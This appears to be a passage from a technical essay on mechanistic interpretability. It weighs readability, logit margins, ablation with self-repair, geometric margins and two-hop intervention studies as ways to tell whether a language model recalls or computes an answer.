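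A defender of the readability view could reply that finding the one item common to "things associated with the Colosseum" and "countries" is a small computation. An example from Chughtai and colleagues seems to support this. A model could memorise which numbers are divisible by 6. Alternatively, one component could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, while the score for "false" is fixed at 1.5. The number 12 then scores 2 for "true", so the model answers "true", while 8 scores only 1, so it answers "false". In this example, a single component gives the answer if the model has memorised it, but only the sum does if the model uses the rule.

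The analogy fails because the two divisibility checks can handle numbers the model has never seen, whereas the subject heads can supply "Italy" only because training linked the Colosseum with Italy. Combining components would not produce the country of a landmark the model had not learned about. Chughtai and colleagues describe facts as stored in lookup tables that work in one direction, which would explain why a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". The combining step narrows a stored list, so the answer to a factual question emerges from the combination but still comes from stored information.

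Their evidence is limited because they used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted the model as right if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. They also compared the heads' highest-scoring answers with selected alternatives, such as other countries, rather than with every token in the vocabulary, so the results don't give a readout multiplicity.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to trace a language model's recall of athletes' sports to individual neurons. They isolated a stack of five MLP layers from a pretrained model that takes in an athlete's name and produces a vector from which the sport can be read. On a filtered set of athletes, this stack alone gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time. Mathematically, it is a lookup table from names to sports, since nothing in most names indicates a sport. Yet the team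 thought they had mostly failed to explain how its neurons produced the answers. They searched hard, on about as simple a lookup as a language model performs, and did not find a neuron for each athlete, though this doesn't prove that no such neurons exist.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up the contributions of all the block's neurons except 27 to which he had assigned other roles. The right token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Heavily constrained completions did well, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France. Balogh concludes that the block adjusts answers that attention has already brought in and doesn't store them. The result covers one block of one small model, and earlier blocks may well hold the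 facts, but it shows that looking for the answer in the final block would usually miss a fact that the model has stored.

An investigator would need to know how often readability fails on answers that are certainly stored before using it as a test. One way to find out would be to measure readout multiplicity on obscure facts and on sums too numerous to store, using the same model and matching the answers for margin and for how common their tokens are. If the facts were emergent about as often as the sums, readability would not separate the two. Scott's comparison controls for margin, but his groups come from the store, so it can't show whether readability separates stored answers from computed ones.

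### Computed answers that a single component supplies

The test can also make a computed answer look as if it was looked up. A late component may copy an answer that earlier components worked out, so the answer is readable in that one component.

The best-known case is a puzzle about names. In the version used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of such prompts right. The model has to work out which name appears only once. A stored answer wouldn't help, because the prompt could use any two names, and changing the second "John" to "Mary" would make "John" the right answer.

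Wang and colleagues traced how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They describe three steps:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads, active at the last position, pass this on in a form that turns later heads' attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

A name-mover head's output therefore points to "Mary", but the head copies whichever name it attends to, and earlier heads determine which name that is. An investigator who looked only at the name-mover head might wrongly conclude that it had stored the answer. As in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, direct logit attribution could give nearly all the credit to the last step. Even if copying is a kind of lookup, this remains a problem for the view that the answer can be read from one component, because the model as a whole selects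 the name to copy by a rule that works for names that never appeared together in its training data.

Wang and colleagues measured success by the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Chughtai and colleagues object that this leaves out half the task, because the model also has to work out that the next word should be a name. The measure also does not establish whether a name-mover head alone would rank "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary, as a readout multiplicity of 1 would require. A group of negative name-mover heads in the circuit even lowers the logit of the right name. These details affect how often the error would occur in practice, but the problem remains for any answer that the model computes early and copies late, which could include a sum worked out in its middle layers.

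Separating the two cases requires testing what the readable component depends on. If the investigator patches in the S-inhibition heads' output from a prompt that repeats Mary's name instead, a name-mover head should shift towards "John". A component that stored the answer to the prompt would not depend on an intermediate comparison of names.

### What counts as a component

Whether an answer is readable also depends on how the investigator divides the network. If both components in the example with tokens A, B and C belonged to the same MLP block, and the investigator treated that block as one component, its output would be (4, 3, 3) and the emergent answer would become readable. An investigator who treats the whole network as one component will find every answer readable.

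Whether a single component already gives the answer could depend on how finely the model is divided. When Scott divides the Qwen model into the same 49 parts as before, about 8 to 10 of them effectively support each winning token. When he divides each attention block into its 14 heads and each MLP block into its roughly 4,900 neurons, the support spreads over about 45 components. He does not report how the share of emergent answers changes between the two levels.

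Heads and neurons are units of the model's design, and training does not necessarily store one fact in each. An attention head can be divided further, because its output is a sum of contributions from the positions it attends to. Chughtai and colleagues divided their mixed heads this way and found that what looked like one component favouring the right answer was the sum of a contribution from the subject and another from the relation. A fact that is readable in a head's output can therefore emerge from adding contributions within that head.

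An alternative to examining single neurons is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. These directions, called features, are often easier to describe than single neurons, so they might correspond better to stored facts. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the neurons of an MLP block are nearly as interpretable as these features. A feature may also be easy to describe without giving the right answer. For example, a feature that responds to ancient Rome may rank "Rome" above "Italy" when the question asks for a country.

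With learned features, the result may also depend on how many features are in the set. A large enough set might include a feature for "the Colosseum is in Italy", so the fact could be read from that feature alone. In a smaller set, the same vector might be a combination of a feature for Rome and one for countries. The model and the way it reached its answer would be the same in both cases.

### How the investigator reads a component

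Direct logit attribution compares a component only with the output vectors of tokens. It detects "Italy" if the component pushes towards the word "Italy", but it can miss the same information if the component carries it in a direction that later layers have to translate first. Geva and colleagues suggest this as one reason why neurons in the lower layers of their model seemed to predict nothing. Two papers from 2026 show how much the method of reading matters, though both read the residual stream after each layer (the sum of everything up to that point) rather than single components.

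In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the right answer's first token entered the top ten, for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The logit lens compares the residual stream at an intermediate layer with the output vectors, as if that layer were the last. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9 per cent of right answers had a first token that did not enter the top ten at any layer before the last. The share was 93.4 per cent in Pythia 6.9B, 89.8 per cent in Gemma 7B, about 70 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and about 27 per cent in Mistral 7B. Gao concludes that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

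Much of this may come from questions that the models got wrong. Gao's measure counts an answer as late whether it first appears at the last layer or never appears. The three models for which he reports accuracy picked the right option only about 19 to 22 per cent of the time, so many of the "late" answers may be ones that the model never favoured. In one of his controls, a sentiment classification task, Pythia and Gemma scored 100 per cent for lateness, which Gao attributes to their being unable to do the task. The same could happen with facts that a model doesn't know.

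He also used a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. In Qwen it gave 85.7 per cent, almost the same as the logit lens, so a fault in the logit lens is a less likely explanation. This check doesn't address unanswered questions, however. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen had a much lower share, 37.3 per cent.

If Gao's results hold up, they count against the idea that stored answers are easier to read. In Qwen, answers to questions about logical falsehoods, which he describes as computable, entered the top ten at layer 22.1 of 28 on average. Answers about history and psychology, which he describes as memorised, appeared only at layer 28. However, this comparison has the same confound, and the logical answers may simply begin with more common words.

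Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" At each layer, he averaged the residual streams of questions to which a model gave the same answer, and used these averages instead of output vectors. He then tested how often a new question's residual stream was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong.

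In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose from 32 per cent at layer 14 to 71 per cent at layer 15, less than halfway through the network, and later peaked at 94 per cent. The other three models had a similar jump at 62 to 71 per cent of their depth. With shuffled answers, the share was only 6 to 8 per cent. When Rana removed every direction the model uses to output the names of the 62 answers, the share in Llama's late layers stayed at 94 per cent. The answer was therefore present in directions that direct logit attribution would not measure.

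Rana also tested whether the model uses this information. When a model had answered wrongly, he shifted its residual stream by the difference between the average residual stream for the right answer and the average for the wrong one. Late in the network, this produced the right answer in 83 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for random shifts of the same size. Before the jump, it corrected at most 1 per cent of wrong answers. Rana suggests that the answer may not reach the last position until the jump, and may then overwrite any earlier change, but he has not tested this. That explanation would fit with what Geva, Bastings and colleagues found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which is that information from the relation reaches the prediction before information from the subject.

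Rana and Gao therefore get very different results for the same family of models. Rana could read Llama's answers from layer 15 of 32, while Gao mostly couldn't until the last layer. Besides using different methods to read the layers, they set different criteria. Rana chose among at most 24 candidate answers of the same kind, while Gao required the answer to rank in the top ten of the whole vocabulary. Rana also tracked the answer that the model gave, so his results include only answers it reached, and he used versions tuned to follow instructions.

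Rana's questions each ask for a single fact, so the jump can't be a sign that the model is computing rather than recalling. He notes that his measures show where the residual stream lies without identifying what moved it there. He adds that questions needing several steps of reasoning may look different.

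## How far the answer is ahead of its nearest rival

On the margin view, lookup differs from computation in how far the winning token's logit is ahead of its nearest rival's, which neither the store nor the search for a readable component takes into account. If a model has stored an answer, the same case probably appeared many times in training and raised the right token's logit each time, so the answer should win easily and survive damage to the network. An answer assembled from partial contributions needs most of them to be about right, so it should win narrowly and change when one of them is missing. The margin is also easy to measure for every token if the logits are visible, since this doesn't require a reference corpus or a decision about how to divide the network into components.

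### From a gap in scores to a distance

For a winning token t and a runner-up v, the margin is

Δ = L_t − L_v

When a language model converts logits into probabilities, a margin of Δ between the top two logits normally makes the winner e^Δ times as probable as the runner-up. A margin of 2 makes it about 7 times as probable, and a margin of 5 about 150 times.

Raw margins depend on the scale of the output vectors. Doubling every output vector would double every margin without changing which token wins. Scott therefore also divides the margin by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors:

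normalised margin = Δ / ‖U_t − U_v‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If r is the final residual stream, after any rescaling, then Δ equals ⟨r, U_t − U_v⟩. The two tokens tie where this inner product is zero, which is on a flat boundary at right angles to U_t − U_v. Moving r straight towards the boundary by a distance s lowers Δ by s × ‖U_t − U_v‖, so the distance from r to the boundary is Δ/‖U_t − U_v‖. The normalised margin is therefore the length of the smallest change to r that would make the two tokens tie.

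Suppose that r = (4, 2) and that there are three candidate tokens.

| Token | Output vector | Logit | Margin of A over it | Distance to a tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | – | – |
| B | (1, 2) | 8 | 2 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
| C | (−1, 5) | 6 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

B is the runner-up, but the boundary with C is nearer. Moving r by 0.8, to (3.52, 2.64), ties A and C at 9.68, while B has only 8.80. Scott's draft equates the normalised margin over the runner-up with the distance to the nearest boundary, but this example shows that the two can differ. His reported distances avoid the problem because he checked the boundary with every token in the vocabulary.

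### Distances in the Qwen models

Scott compared the distances for the three groups of tokens from his store test: retrieved (a rule's first choice), selected (a lower-ranked candidate) and composed (not proposed). He then zeroed the component that added most to each winning logit and recorded how often the prediction changed (flipped). The last column gives the range across the two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

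| | Distance, programming version | Distance, general version | Flipped (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 2.23 | 2.78 | 22–26 |
| Selected | 1.34 | 1.45 | 40–48 |
| Composed | 1.03 | 1.22 | 54–61 |

Retrieved tokens were more than twice as far from the nearest boundary as composed ones. They were also further away than both selected and composed tokens in every Pythia model. The difference between selected and composed tokens is less certain. It was within the noise in the general version of Qwen, and it reversed in Pythia 160M, where Scott had only 13 composed tokens.

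Scott counts selected tokens as retrieval, but their margins are much closer to those of composed tokens. If a wide margin were the sign of lookup, the Qwen models would look up about a quarter of their answers, not 85 per cent. The store's own prediction was seldom the nearest rival of a composed token, so composed tokens do not usually beat it narrowly.

Margin and readability are also only weakly correlated. The correlation across tokens was about 0.15, so each accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Scott presents this as a strength because it gives him two independent measures, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use both as signs of lookup. If two measures are noisy signs of the same thing and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that thing. So if margin had a correlation of 0.9 with lookup, readability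 could have a correlation of only about 0.17 with it, and vice versa.

### Why narrow wins break easily

The flip rates look like separate support for the margin view, because removing one component changes a composed token about 2.4 times as often as a retrieved one. But most of this could follow from the margins themselves. Suppose a component adds 3 to the winner's logit and 0.5 to the runner-up's. Removing it shrinks the margin by 2.5, which changes the answer if the margin was 2 but not if it was 5. In general, component j contributes

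D_j = ⟨d_j, U_t − U_v⟩

to the margin, and if the rest of the network stays the same, the runner-up overtakes when D_j is greater than Δ. Scott found very few flips that broke this rule, 3 out of 300 tests in one model and 17 out of 300 in the other. The calculation is the same whether the model stored the answer or computed it.

He also divided tokens into thirds by margin. Among tokens that at least two components ranked first, the flip rate fell from 76 per cent in the narrowest third to 41 in the middle third and 17 in the widest. Among tokens that no component ranked first, it fell from 69 to 27 to 7. The flip rate therefore drops by about 60 points from the narrowest third to the widest in both groups. Within each third, the groups differ by only 7 to 14 points, and the readable answers, which at least two components ranked first, flip more often. Adding readability to a statistical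 model that already included Δ and D_j barely improved its predictions of flips.

This comparison groups tokens by readability. A direct test would compare flip rates for retrieved and composed tokens with matched margins, but Scott does not publish those rates. The flip rates of the two groups differ by 32 to 35 points, which is well within the range that margin alone produces. Without the matched rates, fragility is best treated as largely a restatement of the margin rather than as further evidence of computation.

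A narrow lead tends to make an answer fragile, but less so when the runner-up is a near-synonym. In the programming version of Qwen, the flip rate fell from 53 to 18 per cent as the direction of the runner-up's output vector approached that of the winner's. A component that raises the logit of "big" tends to raise that of "large" too, so removing it lowers both and leaves their order unchanged.

### Later layers repair the damage

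The rule about D_j and Δ assumes that the rest of the network stays the same, but later layers respond to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this response in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the winning logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, though it should have been at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of useful input.

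To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after the replacement. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the winning token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the loss, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation still detects some of a layer's contribution.

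It is not known why networks compensate for disabled components. Wang and colleagues saw backup heads take over in GPT-2 small and suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

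Repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. If an answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points and one component contributes 5 points to that lead, removing the component should put the answer 2 points behind. But if later layers restore 70 per cent of those 5 points, the lead shrinks by only 1.5 and the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the component was unimportant, much less that the model had stored the answer. Repair can preserve both computed and recalled answers. Wang and colleagues found their backup heads in the puzzle about John and Mary, where the model has to work out the name, while the Chinchilla prompts were about facts.

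Scott found that later layers restored the original token in about half of the cases where the rule predicted a flip. The rate rose with the margin, from 14 per cent for the narrowest margins to 61 per cent for the widest, perhaps partly because a wider margin leaves less to repair. He could not trace the repair to one place, since 18 to 34 per cent of the restored cases stayed restored when he removed any single later block. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, by contrast, one later attention layer did much of the repair. They removed whole layers of a larger model, so the two results may not conflict.

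### What else makes a margin wide or narrow

The winner is e^Δ times as probable as the runner-up, so the margin measures the model's confidence in the winner over the runner-up. Many things besides lookup affect that confidence. The store's rules are most likely to match the model's output where the text is easy to predict, and a model that computed every token would probably have wide margins there too. Word frequency could have a similar effect, because common words are often the rules' top predictions and a model may also give them high probability when the context is uninformative.

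The lead can also be small because there are two good answers. A model may have firmly stored the country that Amsterdam is in and still give similar scores to "Holland" and "Netherlands". Normalising corrects for the distance between the two output vectors, but it can't create a preference when the context doesn't favour either answer.

The margin view has counterexamples in both directions. A model that adds reliably can put almost all its probability on the right digit at each step of a ten-digit sum, because no other digit is correct, even though it can't have stored the sum. When a model recalls a fact that occurred only a few times in training, the right answer may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

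Even when a fact is well known, the right answer does not always have a clear lead. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and measured entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. The average was 2.16 for the 149 right answers, not far below the 2.56 for the wrong ones. In bits, 2.16 is the entropy of an even choice among four or five tokens. Some of the spread may come from different ways of continuing the sentence, such as "The capital of France is located", but that would narrow the lead just as much as doubt about the capital.

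### Confident answers that are not recall

A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) developed a method called PrISM to collect separate examples of each. They tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, and worded each question several ways. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it made the top three for only one. A confident answer counted as exact recall if it was right, its subject was popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact, and their filters found no shortcut that would explain it.

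The test for heuristics used invented people, towns and bands whose names had no entry in the public database Wikidata. GPT-2 XL answered that the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan. For Serok Nuvrome, another invented person, "Ukraine" was among its top answers to six wordings of the citizenship question. The model can't have stored facts about these people. Guessing a country from the sound of a name is a procedure, and here it gives answers as steady as one would expect from a stored fact.

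An answer that ranked third under every wording would still count as confident, so steadiness across wordings does not measure how far an answer is ahead of its rivals. The results with invented names therefore show that a model can give a stable answer without recalling it, but not how far ahead that answer was. Saynova and colleagues also acknowledge that the filters are imperfect.

They did find differences inside the models. They used causal tracing, a form of patching in which they corrupted the subject's name with noise and then restored internal states one at a time. For exact recall, MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject mattered most. For heuristic answers, no position stood out. A small classifier that used these patterns picked the right one of four groups (the fourth was ordinary text) 72 to 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. However,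 the patterns also differed between high-probability and low-probability predictions, so margin is a confound here as well.

A model may answer a factual prompt correctly without recalling the fact. CounterFact is a widely used collection of factual prompts, and researchers had treated GPT-2 XL's right answers to 1,209 of them as recalled facts. Saynova and colleagues found signs of a possible heuristic in 510 of those answers, including "Apple" as the completion of "MacApp, a product created by". McGrath and colleagues also took their 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, so some of the "recall" in their experiment may be heuristic too, although a larger model may have stored more of the facts.

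For margins on answers that the model lacked, there is more direct evidence from trivia questions. Liang and colleagues measured the average logit gap on wrong answers and found that it rose from 0.86 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 3.01 in the 14-billion-parameter version. A gap of 3.01 makes the wrong answer about 20 times as probable as its nearest rival. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share of them above a threshold Δ* is

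C = exp(−Δ* / Δ̄)

For the largest Qwen model, entropy fell below 0.1 at a gap of about 4.75, so the formula gives exp(−4.75/3.01), or 21 per cent. When measured, about 20 per cent of the model's wrong answers had entropy below 0.1, compared with 0.3 per cent of the smallest model's. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but a wide gap was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Some of those wrong answers may be mistakes that the model had stored, so this evidence is less clean than the evidence from the invented people.

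### Distance to the nearest stored answer

Liang and colleagues also propose a "geometric margin", which is easy to confuse with the normalised margin. It is the distance from the model's internal state to the nearest state that goes with a memorised fact:

δ(x) = min_i ‖h(x) − m_i‖

Here h(x) is the final-layer state just before the model answers question x, and m_i is the average of that state over several wordings of a question about memorised fact i. A small distance from h(x) to the nearest m_i indicates recall, whereas on the margin view recall goes with a large distance from the decision boundary. The two measures can disagree, because a state may be far from every boundary, so that the answer is confident, and also far from every memorised fact.

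Their main experiment used information that the model could only memorise. They trained additions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,600 made-up identifiers, such as E000836, each with a random five-digit code. They then tested it on trained identifiers and on new ones, for which it invented codes. The average distance was 22 for trained identifiers and 133 for new ones. Across 450 questions, the geometric margin ranked a random right answer ahead of a random wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for entropy. The difference was larger in practice, when a threshold had to reject every invented code. A threshold on entropy would also have rejected 99.5 per cent of correctly recalled codes, while a threshold on distance would have rejected none of them.

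This success depended on training with 53 different question wordings. With a single wording and all 1,600 identifiers, the score fell to between 31 and 65 per cent (chance is 50), even though the model could still recall the codes in that wording. The measure also did poorly when the prompt gave a different code from the stored one. The average distance was then 102, much closer to the value for unknown identifiers than to the value for trained ones.

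The experiment is also evidence against treating a large ordinary margin as a sign of firm storage. Training on many wordings produced a smaller logit gap than training on one wording (about 17 compared with 21), but more robust recall. When Liang and colleagues added noise equal to 1 per cent of the size of the input vectors, the error rate was about 6 per cent after training on many wordings and 91 per cent after training on one.

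On the 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, which needed no extra training, the geometric margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liang and colleagues built each memorised state by averaging over three wordings of a question, and used only questions the model had answered correctly. So only right answers could be close to an average made from their own fact. If the tested wording was one of the three, even random vectors could produce this result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector of length 1 is about 0.82 from the average of itself and two others, but about 1.15 from the average of three others.

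Results on other kinds of question support this worry. With memorised states built from capitals alone, the score was 17 per cent on languages and 53 per cent on continents. A small network trained to predict the distance for capitals scored 89 per cent on the two together, so the model's states may contain a more general sign of recall.

All these tests compare right answers with wrong ones rather than recalled answers with computed ones. If the model worked out a sum correctly, the answer would have no memorised state of its own, so the geometric margin might group it with the invented codes.

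## Whether the model uses an intermediate result

The distance to a stored answer and the margin both describe the model's state only at the end of its processing, where a computed answer may look just like a recalled one. On another view, based on the earlier steps, a model computes an answer if it forms an intermediate result and changing that result changes the answer to match.

Researchers mostly test this with two-hop questions. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can use the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the intermediate result, which the question doesn't mention. But the model may instead have stored "Austin" as the completion of this sentence, in which case it doesn't need to identify Texas.

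The view that a model computes an answer when it uses an intermediate result is attractive because it makes a specific prediction. If the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, replacing Texas with California inside the model should change its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Ablation usually shows only that the answer becomes wrong. The replacement test also works without a reference corpus.

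A model may learn to join facts because this takes less storage than memorizing every answer. Suppose it stores r facts about each of N things, and each fact leads to another of those things. It then has N × r facts to store, but there are N × r² two-hop questions and N × r³ three-hop questions. With a million things and ten facts about each, there are 10 million facts, 100 million two-hop answers and a billion three-hop answers. A model that can join facts needs to store only the 10 million facts. However, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which studies how much transformers of different sizes can learn, finds support for the idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. That would take 20 million entries, still far fewer than the 110 million needed to store every fact and every two-hop answer.

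If the view is right, the model computes the join between the two facts, though it may still look up each fact. The join counts as a procedure because the same steps can connect two facts that no text has ever connected.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence about Dallas. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of 30 million features that are easier to label than neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

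The team then traced which features activated which others, and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. That group and the Texas group together promote "Austin".

This diagram describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on Claude itself by pushing each group's activity below zero. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the group for naming a capital almost unchanged, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made Claude give answers that were not capitals.

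For the swap, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas. The team also found that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut that links Dallas directly to Austin.

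### What the swap leaves open

A stored completion of the Dallas sentence can't explain "Sacramento". Claude must have used the information in the California features as the question requires. This result is stronger evidence than a readable component or a narrow margin, because it shows what the answer depends on.

A successful swap does not show how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step route. Suppose that this route adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. If an investigator replaces Texas with California at the usual strength, the contributions are 3 for "Austin" and 2 for "Sacramento", so the answer stays the same. At double strength, the contribution for "Sacramento" rises to 4 and the answer changes, even though most of the support for "Austin" had come from the shortcut. The result therefore depends on the strength of the intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues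 report that some swaps in which the new middle term was not a US state needed a stronger one. The investigator could better estimate the size of the shortcut by suppressing Texas without adding anything and measuring how much of the logit for "Austin" remains, although this estimate could also be wrong if later layers compensate for the suppression.

The substitute model is a smaller problem for the swap than for the diagram, because the swap changed Claude's own internal states and Claude produced the answer. The effects on intermediate features are weaker evidence. The method holds the activity of earlier layers at values the investigator chose, so some of these effects are bound to agree with the diagram. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as the most important check. They also say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of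 the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can join two facts internally, but not how often it does.

The view also has a more basic difficulty, which is that every answer from a network with many layers passes through intermediate states, even a stored answer. A lookup could turn the Dallas sentence into an arbitrary internal code and then into "Austin". Replacing this code with the one for the Oakland sentence would also produce "Sacramento". The model's representation of Texas is more than an arbitrary code if it also works in other questions. To test this, an investigator could move the California features into prompts that ask for the state's governor or largest city, and see whether those answers change too. The feature labels are already some evidence of this, since researchers label a feature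 by looking at the many different texts that activate it.

### Questions filtered for shortcuts

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata to look for the two-step route across many questions. One prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle term is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The six Llama and Pythia models they used are old and small by current standards, so the models' accuracy matters less than the study's design.

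To exclude questions a model could answer by a shortcut, they gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

To find the middle term, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to translate one of its internal states into words. The investigator takes the state at the word "Imagine" and inserts it into a different prompt, which lists several names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the investigator counts the state as containing him. Biran and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers by back-patching, which is copying a state from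 a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and running the rest of the network again. The figures below are percentages, and the last column uses the better of two positions for each model.

| Model | Middle term found, right answers | Middle term found, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49 | 48 | 36 |
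| Llama 3 8B | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 | 78 | 66 |
| Pythia 12B | 73 | 61 | 63 |

In three of the six models, the middle term was about as easy to find when the answer was wrong as when it was right. A middle term can therefore be present in the model without leading to the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises this and later work as showing that the model often retrieves the middle term correctly, but its later layers often don't use it. Decoding "John Lennon" from the network is therefore not enough to show that the model used that name to reach its answer.

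The decoding may also detect an intermediate result that the state doesn't contain. Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single success as enough. The new prompt also elicits a description, and a description of the song "Imagine" could easily mention John Lennon even if the state contained only the song. Asking for something unrelated to the performer, such as the year of the song, would be a useful control. If John Lennon appeared just as often, the model would be recalling him whenever it read the title.

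Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of the layers. The middle term usually appeared at the word "Imagine" in early layers, and the answer appeared at the last position in later ones. In Llama 3 8B, for prompts it got right, they appeared on average at about layers 9 and 13.5. If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that store whom he married may already have run. Back-patching runs those layers again with the later result, and for 36 to 66 per cent of wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. But a model with 32 layers offers 496 such choices at each position, and only one had to work. It would help to know how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another musician. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models handle the hops in layer order at all.

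They also tested whether information travels from "Imagine" to the last position, partly by blocking attention between the two. They found signs of this in 78 to 97 per cent of the prompts that the models got right. This result can't distinguish the two routes, because a direct link from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" would also have to carry information between those positions.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes how to measure the two stages separately. The investigator changes the first term of the question, which changes both the middle term and the answer, and then restores one component at a time. Each component gets one score for bringing back the original middle term and another for bringing back the original answer. A component that affects only the middle term may be retrieving something the model never uses. A component that affects only the answer could belong to either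 the second hop or a shortcut.

### Why it matters which words occur together

The filters in *Hopping Too Late* each remove part of the question, so they can miss an answer that the model stored for the whole question. They also don't check the training text. Articles about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so the model could have learned to link the song with her directly. If that link is active only when the question also asks about a performer's spouse, neither shortened prompt will reveal it.

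A stricter filter would drop every question whose first term and answer appear together anywhere in the training text. A model that still answered the remaining questions correctly would be much more likely to have joined the facts itself. But filtering documents on this scale is hard, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and when a developer keeps the training text secret, an investigator has to search a substitute. They cite evidence that stored answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions without written reasoning. They also note that performance in earlier experiments varied a lot between subject areas, as one would expect if the training text connected some pairs of facts and not others.

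### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by making up the facts. They invented 693 sets of three names, linked by facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They taught these facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the answer to a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the missing two-hop questions.

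The models learned the separate facts and could usually join them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the right city no more probability than a random city from the other answers. Since the models had trained on two-hop answers from 450 sets, they seem to have stored those answers one by one instead of learning a general way to join facts.

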